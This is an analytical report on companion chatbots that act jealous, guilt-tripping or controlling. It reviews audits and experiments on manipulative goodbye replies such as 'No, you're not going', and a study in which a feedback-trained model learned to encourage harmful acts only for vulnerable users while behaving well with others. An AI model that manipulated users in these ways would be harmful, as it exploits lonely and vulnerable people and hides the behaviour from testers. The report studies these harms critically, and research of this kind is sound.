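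Firms have kept working on engagement since 2023. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes "optimizing for user retention" as part of how the company develops its models. PaperAgent's *How CharacterFlywheel Scales Engaging LLMs* summarises a project that deployed 15 successive versions of a social chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, using reward models among other methods. Both sources concern engagement in general, not jealous, guilt-inducing or controlling behaviour in particular.

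Training for approval, such as a thumbs-up, should usually make a companion more agreeable and less jealous, because few people give a thumbs-up to an accusation of cheating. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained on. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, including this one, had combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that these changes had weakened the main signal "holding sycophancy in check".

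Training on user ratings could make a companion chatbot act jealous with the few people who respond well to jealousy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users who wanted to do something harmful gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. The model behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging violence, theft and drug use.

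The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because the text about each user implied either that they were gullible and relied too much on the chatbot, or that they were independent.

A companion app may have similar clues about its users. Replika asks new users about their mental health, and people tell their companions about break-ups and lonely weekends. If two users in a hundred reward a jealous reply, training could in principle teach Rowan to sulk with those two and tell the other 98 to have fun. A tester posing as an ordinary user would probably miss the sulking.

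Williams and colleagues' attempts to reduce the harmful behaviour had worrying results. Mixing in safety training reduced it only a little, even though the model did better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. However, the study didn't look at companion chatbots or jealousy, and real people rarely reveal their weaknesses as clearly as its simulated users did.

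### Why a company might leave it in

A company that didn't ask for jealousy could still notice and remove it. Knox and colleagues suggest several reasons why this might not happen, in a list of possible causes of "high attachment anxiety". They use the term for companions that are needy, manipulate users who spend time with others, or turn hostile when users are unavailable. They present each cause as a hypothesis for others to test.

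Besides training data and engagement targets, they point to commercial incentives to put engagement ahead of users' wellbeing. They also think companies develop products too quickly to test how a relationship changes over time. That would fit the dress case, where the controlling behaviour appeared only later. Developers also have few accepted standards for how a companion should behave, so they face little pressure to add safeguards.

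Designers may want some jealousy, because a partner who never minds anything can seem less real. Some users also choose insecure or controlling characters, perhaps modelled on ones they admire in fiction. Knox and colleagues see a conflict between giving people what they want now and giving them what they would want on reflection, as when someone hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit.

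The last proposed cause is that a digital companion is always available and can constantly monitor its user. This explains how its jealousy could become more intense than a human partner's, but not why it would be jealous to begin with.

One of their own examples, the popular chatbot XiaoIce, complicates the argument about engagement. It was explicitly optimised for engagement, yet its designers wanted it to be "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". A company can try to hold people's attention with a companion who never complains, so we can't tell from an engagement target alone whether a character will be jealous.

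### Why a transcript doesn't reveal the cause

A chatbot's jealous remark, such as "Sam again? That's twice this month", could come from a company's prompt, a persona written by a stranger, a habit learned from novels or a reward model that scored it higher than kinder drafts. The chat transcript would look the same in each case because it leaves out the system prompt, any hidden character definition, the rejected drafts and the model's training history.

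Asking the character why it behaves this way doesn't help much, because the model answers in character. If a jealous character replies that his ex cheated on him, the model may have invented the ex on the spot.

Companies can train a personality into the model itself, so a character could act jealous even if its instructions never mention jealousy. A leaked prompt therefore may not reveal the cause. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that training a personality is more robust than prompting for one, although public research on such training was still scarce in mid-2026.

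Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What would test it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's prompt | Compare replies with and without the jealous line | The company, or outsiders with a leaked prompt and the same model |
| Another user's persona | Copy the character and delete the line | Its creator, or anyone if the definition is public |
| The model's training text | Train two models on different text and give them the same neutral persona | The company, or researchers with an open model |
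| Engagement training | Compare the model before and after that training | Usually only the company |

A single pair of replies wouldn't be enough, because the same model gives different answers to the same message. Suppose researchers collect 200 replies to "I'm seeing Sam on Friday" from each of two versions of Rowan, one with the line and one without it. If 90 replies are jealous with the line and 4 without it, the line causes most of the jealous replies. If 40 are still jealous without it, the model itself tends to reply jealously, and the researchers would have to look at its training.

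Outsiders could test whether the training of Chai's 2023 system favoured jealous replies, because Irvine and colleagues released their models, their code and a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. A researcher could write pairs of replies that differ only in jealousy, such as "Have fun with Sam" and "Sam again?", and check which the reward model scores higher. For most current apps, the equivalent evidence would be internal test results and design documents, which a company might publish or a court might force it to hand over.

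Outsiders can also test the app itself. Rauh and colleagues left each of the five apps they studied alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours, and recorded the notifications that arrived. This method can show that a company built its app to contact users who stay away. It would partly explain the case of the woman whose Character.AI companion sent her jealous messages while she was visiting her boyfriend. The company's software sent those notifications, but the jealous wording could have come from the persona, the model or her earlier chats.

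## How often do companion apps behave this way?

No audit so far has measured how often companion apps act jealous. The best figures come from a 2025 audit of how five popular apps respond to goodbyes. More than a third of the replies pressured the user to stay, and roughly one in eight did so by acting hurt or refusing to let the user go. The other evidence comes from a hands-on review of five apps, six years of Replika screenshots on Reddit, and tests of language models outside any app.

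### Saying goodbye 1,200 times

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School ran the audit with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. They had one of OpenAI's GPT models play the user instead of a real person. The model chatted casually for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team recorded the chatbot's reply and repeated this until they had 200 replies from each of six apps.

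The team started every conversation fresh, so the apps couldn't draw on earlier chats. On Replika, that meant creating a new profile each time. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. They reached Chai and Flourish through an API, a connection that lets programs exchange data. Two people read the replies and marked the ones they considered emotionally manipulative.

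| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | Likely range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | 25–38% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | 21–33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–19% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–2% |

The last column was calculated for this report from the counts, and it accounts only for random variation in a sample of 200. PolyBuzz and Talkie are too close to rank, as are Replika and Character.AI, but chance can't explain the gap between the two pairs.

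The first five rows add up to 374 replies out of 1,000, which is the 37.4% that the team reports as its main result. That figure leaves out Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 374 out of 1,200, or 31%.

De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". Haebom's machine-written summary of the paper gives a different number, 43%, which seems to come from an earlier draft, and the paper's closing discussion still contains the phrase "nearly half". The newer abstracts, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), give "over one-third", which fits the 37.4%, and neither names a journal.

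### Six ways to stop someone leaving

The team sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel they are going too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
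| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Dangles a reason to stay: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 58 |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission: "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 12 |

The counts add up to 401, not 374, because some replies used more than one tactic.

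Emotional neglect is a kind of guilt appeal, and restraint is the closest tactic here to control. Together they account for at most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or about 13%. Some replies were counted under more than one tactic, but even if all of those combined these two, the total would be at least 102. So between 10% and 13% of goodbyes on these five apps drew a reply that used guilt or restraint.

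None of the six tactics is jealousy. The simulated user only said that it was leaving and didn't mention anyone it was going to see, so the characters had no rival to be jealous of.

The largest category, premature exit, is also the most debatable. Polite hosts say "You're leaving already?", and many people would find a character cold if it never said anything similar. The two coders agreed almost perfectly on how to categorize the replies, but that shows only that they applied the definitions in the same way. If we exclude the premature-exit replies as good manners, at least 246 replies remain, or about a quarter.

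Restraint may be part of a role-play that the user wanted. In the team's example, the character begins by grabbing the user by the arm, and people write action this way in role-play. On Character.AI, a popular character might be a kidnapper or a vampire whose creator wanted it to behave that way. The simulated user was making small talk and hadn't asked to be held captive, but a person who chose the character might have asked for that.

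### Why the apps differ

Flourish is built around mental health and wellbeing, and De Freitas's team takes its lack of manipulative replies as support for the idea that a company's aims for its app shape how the app responds when users say goodbye. Flourish at least shows that a chatbot can hold a friendly conversation and then let the user leave. But it is one app, and it differs from the others in more than its aims. On a platform like Talkie, for example, the audit's results also reflected the personalities of the popular characters.

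Chai's result is harder to explain that way. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics at all, less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. Yet its developers openly trained their 2023 chatbot to send whichever reply was most likely to get an answer, which seems likely to encourage attempts to keep users from leaving.

This may be because the chatbot has changed since 2023, or because its training favoured cheerful questions over guilt. The way the team collected replies could also matter, since the two apps they reached through an API, Chai and Flourish, had the two lowest rates. If an API leaves out some of the instructions that the phone app adds, the audit would have missed their effect. Whatever the reason, we can't predict an app's exit messages just from knowing that its maker wants engagement.

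### How often would a real user meet this?

The 37% is a share of the conversations in which users said goodbye, and most people don't say goodbye to a chatbot. In a study before the audit, De Freitas's team found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps announced that they were leaving. The rest presumably just closed the app, so the character had no goodbye to respond to.

If a quarter of conversations end with a goodbye and 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, about 9 in every 100 conversations would include one. About 3 in 100 would include guilt or restraint. Someone who chats once a day would meet one of the six tactics about every eleven days, and guilt or restraint about once a month. These estimates are rough because the team reports the share of users who say goodbye, not the share of conversations that end with one.

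Some people would get manipulative replies much more often. The team also found that users were more likely to say goodbye after a longer conversation, so the people who treat the chatbot most like a person give it the most chances to reply this way. If the audit's rate held, a PolyBuzz user who always says goodnight would get a manipulative reply most nights.

The 37% figure may also misstate the rate for companion apps in general because it gives every app the same weight, however many people use it. If most goodbyes happen on Character.AI, the true average is closer to 26%. The audit also predates late May 2025, when the team began testing whether messages from it keep people talking, so the apps have had a year and a half to change.

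The biggest gap is that each simulated user had known its companion for only four exchanges. The team argues that because the tactics appeared so early, they must be part of how the apps normally behave. That is a fair reading, but companions might behave differently after six months. A character with a long shared history might be clingier, as the one that forbade a dress was, or it might have learned from the user's relaxed goodbyes not to protest.

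### Telling five apps that it's over

In their review of five companion apps, Rauh and colleagues told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

Nomi's character, as described earlier, begged the researchers not to go. Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's expressed concern and asked why they wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing, but the character eventually walked away. Paradot's character sent a picture of its face with a blank expression and no words. The researchers found this odd, and it was probably a glitch.

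By the Harvard audit's standards, Nomi's reply would count as emotional neglect, and the questions from Linky and Replika might count as pressure to respond. But each app gave only one reply. An app that sends guilt appeals 30% of the time would send none in seven out of ten such tests. Rauh and colleagues describe the replies as single messages, not a systematic test of the models.

The review is better evidence about the parts of an app that are the same for everyone. The researchers counted dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests and towards the company's, whether or not anyone intended it. They recorded 276 across the five apps. Many had nothing to do with the character. For example, the most common kind in one large group was a lopsided choice, such as a big "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" for declining.

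These counts don't match how emotionally the characters replied when the user said they were leaving. Replika had the most dark patterns, with 63, but replied fairly mildly, while the most emotional reply came from Nomi, which had the fewest, with 50. A regulator who inspected only an app's interface could therefore miss guilt-inducing messages from its character.

Rauh and colleagues found one direct sign of jealousy, a category of obsessive "Yandere" characters on Linky. Users can choose these characters, but the researchers don't report how many do. A later section on what users want covers how many Character.AI personas fit a similar description.

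They also noticed that characters claimed a bond with the user almost at once and that pining was common from the first conversation. This fits the Harvard finding that guilt-tripping can appear after four exchanges. The two studies covered ten of the hundreds of apps on the market, with Replika included in both.

### Six years of Replika screenshots

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, a study of conversations that Replika users posted online, includes long relationships. Its data came from everything public on Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. After cleaning, the dataset contained 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

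Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 items and listed 13 harmful behaviours, including sexual misconduct and privacy violations. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. The study classed 29.3% of all the material as harmful.

The study reports the size of each category as a share of the harmful cases, and these percentages would be much smaller as shares of all the excerpts.

| Behaviour | Cases | Share of harmful cases | Share of all excerpts |
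|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Disregard for the user's feelings | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Control | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Manipulation | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The study counts jealousy as manipulation, but some jealous messages may have been counted as control instead, because that category includes clingy lines such as "I'll do anything to make you stay with me". Together the two categories make up 2.8% of the excerpts, and clearly not all of those cases involved jealousy. In the conversations users posted, Replika ignored people's feelings more often than it acted possessively toward them.

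People post screenshots of chats that are funny, touching or alarming, and rarely of ordinary pleasant ones, which would make harmful behaviour look more common than it is. But users who have come to accept a jealous companion as normal may never think to post about it, and those who are ashamed of the relationship may not post at all, which would make it look less common. We can't tell which effect is larger.

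Users also staged some of the scenes. In one popular challenge on the forum, they gave their Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. A user who wanted a dramatic screenshot could just as easily have tried to provoke jealousy by announcing a date with someone else.

The two researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 posts, or 22.7%, but the rate for the whole collection is 29.3%. That difference is too large to be due to sampling chance. GPT-4o probably applied the definitions more loosely than the researchers did. Its agreement with them was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this acceptable, but it leaves plenty of room for error in a category of only 365 cases.

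The collection also stops in March 2023 and covers one app, Replika, running on models that are now very old. Later researchers have used it as a catalogue of what a companion can do to someone over months or years, and it is good for that, but we can't use it to estimate how often Replika does any of it today.

### Tests of the models underneath

Testing a language model outside an app avoids relying on which users choose to post, because every model gets the same prompts. But such a test leaves out the company's system prompt, stored memories, notifications and usually the character.

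*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of dark pattern. On average, the models showed one of these, "user retention", in 77% of the relevant conversations. The rates ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

Those numbers measure something much milder than the Harvard audit did, although they look far worse. *DarkBench* counts a reply as user retention if the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially in a way that misrepresents what it is. A chatbot that warmly agrees to be somebody's friend can therefore count without being clingy. The prompts were also designed to elicit this behaviour. All 14 models are now out of date, so the 77% doesn't show how the models behind companion apps behave in late 2026.

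Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) studied something closer to companionship in *INTIMA*. They took themes from 53 Reddit posts by people who had become attached to ChatGPT and turned them into 368 messages that such a user might send. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. They sent the messages to four models and used a fifth to score the replies.

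Two of their labels are relevant here. "Retention" means keeping the conversation going beyond what the user needs, for instance with follow-up questions. "Isolation" means presenting the AI as better than human company, which is about as close to possessiveness as the test's labels come. Isolation was the rarest of the four traits that encourage attachment, and when it appeared, the scoring model mostly rated it low or medium. It was most common in replies to users who were vulnerable or described the chatbot as a friend or lover.

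Newer models show much the same pattern. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used the *INTIMA* labels to score the replies of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to a simulated user who opened up about personal problems or pulled back from them. It scored human supporters from a collection of emotional-support conversations the same way. All eight models scored higher than the humans on retention, by as much as 1.2 points. The largest gap on isolation was 0.33, and at least one model scored slightly below the humans.

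So a general-purpose model with no persona seems much more likely to ask another question than to criticize the user's friends. This matches the interviews, where Chen and Hiniker heard about constant follow-up questions from people using several different apps, and about outright jealousy from only three. The test results also suggest that when a companion acts possessive, the persona or the company's instructions are likely causes. Neither test can confirm that, because neither had the models play a jealous character.

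### What happens when the user pushes

The most recent test, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), does give the models characters. It includes 100 scenarios for each of the 13 harmful behaviours from the Replika study. One model played a user with a detailed background, such as a stressful job or few friends, and another played a companion suited to that user. A third judged whether the companion showed the harmful behaviour.

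Averaged over ten models, 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange conversations included harmful behaviour. These rates cover 13 kinds of behaviour, including control and manipulation but also hate speech and encouraging drug use. Liao and colleagues report that even models with good overall scores remained prone to control, manipulation, disregard and infidelity.

The results for longer conversations don't show that companions get worse as a relationship develops. The simulated user was set up to draw out a particular behaviour and kept pressing for it, so seven exchanges gave it seven attempts. If each attempt had an independent 9.8% chance of success, about 51% of the longer conversations would have produced the behaviour. The actual figure was well below that, probably because some models didn't produce it in certain scenarios however often the user tried.

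Among the seven-exchange conversations that went wrong, 44% did so only after the third exchange. An auditor who stops early will therefore miss many failures, including any jealousy that appears only after the user has mentioned the same friend a few times.

Failure rates varied widely between models. After seven exchanges, GPT-5.6 Luna had failed in 5.4% of conversations and Qwen3-32B, an older model that anyone can download, in 57.9%. Companion apps rarely say which model they use, and every reply costs them money. Two apps with identical characters could therefore behave very differently because one runs on a cheaper model.

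None of this shows how often companions misbehave in ordinary use, because few people deliberately try to make them do so. A better approach would be to test the apps themselves with simulated ordinary users, in longer conversations than the Harvard team's. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a framework of this kind, in which language models play users who each have a consistent personality.

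The same method could measure jealousy. Half the simulated users would tell their companion, "I'm off to bed," and the other half, "I'm off to dinner with Sam." If 10% of the characters gave sulky replies to the first message and 25% to the second, the dinner with Sam would account for the extra 15 percentage points. Repeating the test after a week and again after three months would show whether sulky replies about Sam become less common over time.

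## Do guilt and possessiveness keep people in the conversation?

Guilt and possessiveness do keep people in the conversation, but on average for less than a minute. The best evidence comes from three experiments that De Freitas and colleagues ran in May and June 2025, using exit messages from their audit of companion apps. People sent less than one extra message on average when a chatbot begged them not to leave, compared with more than three when it hinted that it had something more to say. Begging also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

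The experiments tested guilt appeals and one controlling message. The chatbot never mentioned a rival, so the experiments don't show whether jealous remarks would keep people talking.

### One goodbye, six replies

In the main experiment, the team paid 1,161 adults from an online research panel $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-4 and designed to sound like a companion app. Afterwards, a pop-up told them to say goodbye, and they picked one of three messages, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie then sent one of six replies, chosen at random.

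At that point a button appeared, and participants could click it to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The team paid them 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't tell them beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

The table gives the average per person after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent | Words written | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
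| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 seconds |
| Guilt appeal: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 seconds |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 seconds |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 seconds |
| Curiosity hook: "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 seconds |

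All five manipulative replies drew more messages than the neutral one, by more than chance would explain. The guilt appeal, which included "Please don't leave, I need you!", had the smallest effect. It did no better than the mild "You're leaving already?", so the begging seems to have added nothing. Restraint, in which Jessie also grabbed the user by the arm, drew somewhat more messages than guilt did.

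The neutral reply makes all of these effects look a little more impressive than they are. "Goodbye and take care" closes the conversation, while the other five replies give the user something to respond to. Guilt kept people in the conversation longer than that goodbye, but a friendly question such as "Bye! What are you having for dinner?" might have drawn just as many answers, and the team didn't test anything like it.

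### Where the figure of 14 comes from

News coverage of this research usually leads with a figure that applies only to the curiosity hook. Harvard Gazette, for example, wrote that the tactics increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14-fold.

The "14x more" figure also doesn't quite match the data, since 3.60 divided by 0.23 is nearly 16. The team seems to have counted only the increase, so "14x more" means an increase of 14 times the neutral group's figure. The same subtraction gives the paper's other headline numbers, six times more words and five times more time. Without the subtraction, the guilt appeal got four times as many messages as the neutral reply.

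Ratios like these look large because hardly anyone wrote back after the neutral goodbye. On average, people who received the guilt appeal sent about 0.7 more messages and stayed about 26 seconds longer than people who didn't. The curiosity hook added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds per person.

Even the hook's lead is partly due to its wording. Jessie said there was one more thing to say and then stopped, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to write back. The messages people sent after the hook averaged about five words, half as long as those in the other groups. Many were presumably like one the paper quotes, "Sure what is it?"

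### Anger, curiosity and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how enjoyable it would have been to continue. The team then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor, such as a feeling.

The method multiplies two links. One is how much the reply changed the feeling, and the other is how much more people wrote when they had more of that feeling. Suppose the guilt appeal raised anger by 20 points, and every 10 points of anger went with 0.1 more messages. Anger would then account for 0.2 of the 0.7 extra messages that the guilt appeal produced. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.7.)

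Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on all three measures. For the guilt appeal, the effect through curiosity was in the opposite direction, perhaps because a needy chatbot made people less interested in what it would write next.

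Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the conversation, even after the message written to induce it, and neither did enjoyment. The team had half expected the result for guilt, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and fifteen minutes is too short to become close to Jessie.

The team interprets the anger as reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. That urge would normally help a person leave, but in a chat people resist by typing, and the app counts an angry reply like "You can't stop me" as engagement, just as it would an affectionate one.

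This is plausible, but De Freitas and colleagues measured only half of reactance. They asked whether participants felt angry, aggravated or mad, but not whether they felt their freedom was threatened. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), an experiment on how chatbots give feedback, measured both irritation and threat to freedom. Someone could find Jessie's whining annoying without feeling trapped by it.

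A bigger problem is that the team randomised the replies but not the feelings, and participants gave their ratings after the conversation ended. A person who stayed and then read a second round of pleading may have become angry because they stayed.

Two of the researchers read transcripts of 250 conversations, 50 for each of the five manipulative replies, all from people who sent at least one more message after the reply. They sorted the responses into categories, and a response could fit more than one.

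| Reply | Polite | Curious | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal | 54% | 2% | 21% |
| Premature exit | 55% | 11% | 6% |
| Pressure to respond | 39% | 24% | 11% |
| Restraint | 43% | 13% | 33% |
| Curiosity hook | 22% | 100% | 4% |

Across all five groups, 75% of these people restated that they were leaving, so a good part of the "engagement" was repeated goodbyes.

Politeness was the most common response to guilt, but the mediation analysis left it out because the team hadn't asked participants to rate it. One person answered Jessie's "Don't I matter to you at all?" with "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

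So the guilt appeal probably kept people in the conversation mainly out of politeness and irritation. People can feel no guilt about leaving a chatbot and still find it awkward to leave while it is begging them to stay. De Freitas made a similar point about human farewells, telling the Harvard Gazette that "you might say goodbye like 10 times before leaving".

### Five minutes or fifteen

In early June 2025 the team ran a second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population. Half chatted with Jessie for five minutes and half for fifteen. When they said goodbye, Jessie answered with either the neutral reply or the curiosity hook.

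The hook worked again, and equally well after both chats. It raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change their expected enjoyment. This is a solid replication of the same team's earlier result, with a better sample.

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work "even if we do this after just five minutes", and added that nobody should feel immune. That's a fair summary for the curiosity hook, but the team never tested guilt or restraint after five minutes. Those tactics should be treated separately, because a stranger can make you curious by saying they have something to tell you, but would seem odd if they said they existed solely for you.

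De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better after much longer or more intimate conversations. Their experiment didn't test this, because it compared five-minute conversations with fifteen-minute ones, and companion relationships can last for years.

### The risk of driving people away

The third experiment tested whether manipulative replies could hurt the company that uses them. The 1,137 participants imagined using an app by an invented firm, Companiona. They read a single exchange in which a user said, "I'm going to head off now," and the chatbot answered with one of the five manipulative replies or a neutral "Okay. That's all for now." Then they rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to complain about it to others.

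| Reply | Intention to quit | Intention to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 43 | 36 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 |
| Guilt appeal | 70 | 62 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 |

The guilt appeal and restraint put people off by far the most, while the scores for the curiosity hook and premature exit were not clearly different from neutral. The guilt appeal looks like a poor choice for the company because it tied for last at holding people's attention and was the second most off-putting tactic.

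A guilt appeal that adds 26 seconds increases daily time in the app by about 2% for a user who chats for 20 minutes a day and always says goodbye. If the appeals drove away more than about one such user in fifty, the company would end up with less chat time overall.

Most conversations end without a goodbye, so the chatbot has no opportunity to send a manipulative reply to one. The team reported that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye, but that figure fits only one of its three datasets, from an older chatbot called Cleverbot. In the other two, the figure was about 12%. Using that rate would roughly halve the earlier estimate of 9 manipulative exit messages per 100 conversations.

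The quitting scores have a major limitation because they come from people who had only read two lines of someone else's chat on a fictional app, and none of them actually quit. Even the neutral reply scored 46, and it's hard to believe that real users would be close to abandoning a companion because it said "Okay." The differences between the replies' scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

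After the first experiment, real complaints turned up by accident when one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit and other participants joined in. They called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". One was reminded of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left. According to the paper, the thread prompted the team to study the risks to companies. It is also the closest the research comes to possessiveness, though the people who posted were probably the ones who minded most.

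Chai's 2023 experiment with real users is consistent with this, since the training goal that made conversations longest did the least to bring people back. A company could test guilt directly by removing guilt appeals for half of its users and comparing how many in each group still use the app after 30 days. Removing the appeals would be more ethical than adding them, and any large app has enough users for the test.

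### Why the subtle tactic is harder to resist

People rated all five replies, including the curiosity hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't hold it against the app. De Freitas's data therefore suggest that people notice the manipulation and don't much mind it. This differs slightly from his own view, reported by Karpas (2026) in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hook.

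Other research supports the idea that people object to blatant tactics but overlook subtle ones. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants reviewed eleven conversations, each containing a different kind of dark pattern. They readily spotted breaches of strong social norms, such as sexualised role-play, but often missed flattery and politeness, or treated them as normal chatbot behaviour. "Before you go..." is harder to recognise as a breach than "No, you're not going", because people say it in ordinary conversation.

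According to the newer abstract from Harvard VPAL, curiosity did less to keep people talking when they believed the chatbot meant to manipulate them. If so, a hook that appears every night may stop working once the user notices that the "one more thing" is never very interesting. A company that wants to keep people talking would have a reason to vary its hooks and little reason to use guilt.

### Would it work on someone who is attached?

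Jessie's conversation partners were strangers doing a paid task, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the results. People on research panels have other tasks waiting, so they have a reason to leave at once. But they were following a pop-up instruction when they said goodbye and didn't need to be anywhere else, so staying another minute was little trouble.

The more important difference is that they had no history with Jessie. There is plenty of evidence that attached users feel guilty. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts about AI companions, apparently written by teenagers. Users felt guilt and obligation towards their companion even when they knew it was artificial.

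Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 paper in which De Freitas offers an explanation: a companion gives comfort but also appears to need looking after, so users can come to feel responsible for it. In one study the article mentions, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is strange coming from Jessie, but it might be very hard to ignore from a companion the user has confided in for two years.

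In that case, guilt would have a stronger effect than the experiments measured. But attachment could also weaken the effect. A long-term user has probably said goodnight hundreds of times and found the companion cheerful the next morning. The pleading may become a routine part of saying goodnight, or the user may stop noticing it.

In individual cases, chatbots' emotional displays have drawn some users in and pushed others away. Among the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, a tender farewell made one woman doubt her decision to delete Replika, while the woman whose chatbot threatened suicide ended the relationship and is afraid to start another. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of love, resentment and guilt towards AI companions, found the same split. After a conflict, some users go back to treating the companion as a faulty program, while others become more involved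 because they worry that it no longer cares about them.

If guilt makes some people leave and others stay, an average such as 0.93 messages could hide both effects. Clingy characters might drive away many of a company's casual users but keep a smaller group who can't bring themselves to leave. The experiments so far can't rule this out because they didn't measure attachment or what the same people did the following week.

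### What happens over weeks and months

Nobody outside the Harvard team seems to have repeated the goodbye experiments. The longer studies since then look at warmth, romance or heavy use, and none isolates the effect of guilt or possessiveness.

The strongest evidence is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In its main part, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adjusting its internal activity rather than giving it written instructions.

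People found the moderately warm versions the most engaging and the warmest ones somewhat off-putting. In the first session, the versions that sought a relationship scored 11 points higher for engagement than the ones that avoided it, but by the twentieth session they scored only 4 points higher. Meanwhile, participants reported more sadness each week when their conversations ended, and this rose faster with the warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access.

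So people liked these chatbots less over time but found it harder to part from them. That is a reason to expect a guilt appeal in week four to work better than one sent to people who had just met Jessie, though the trial included no guilt appeals.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the real chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long as after other messages. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people turn to romance when they already have time for a long conversation. It would be unwise to generalise from only 19 users, all of whom reported harm.

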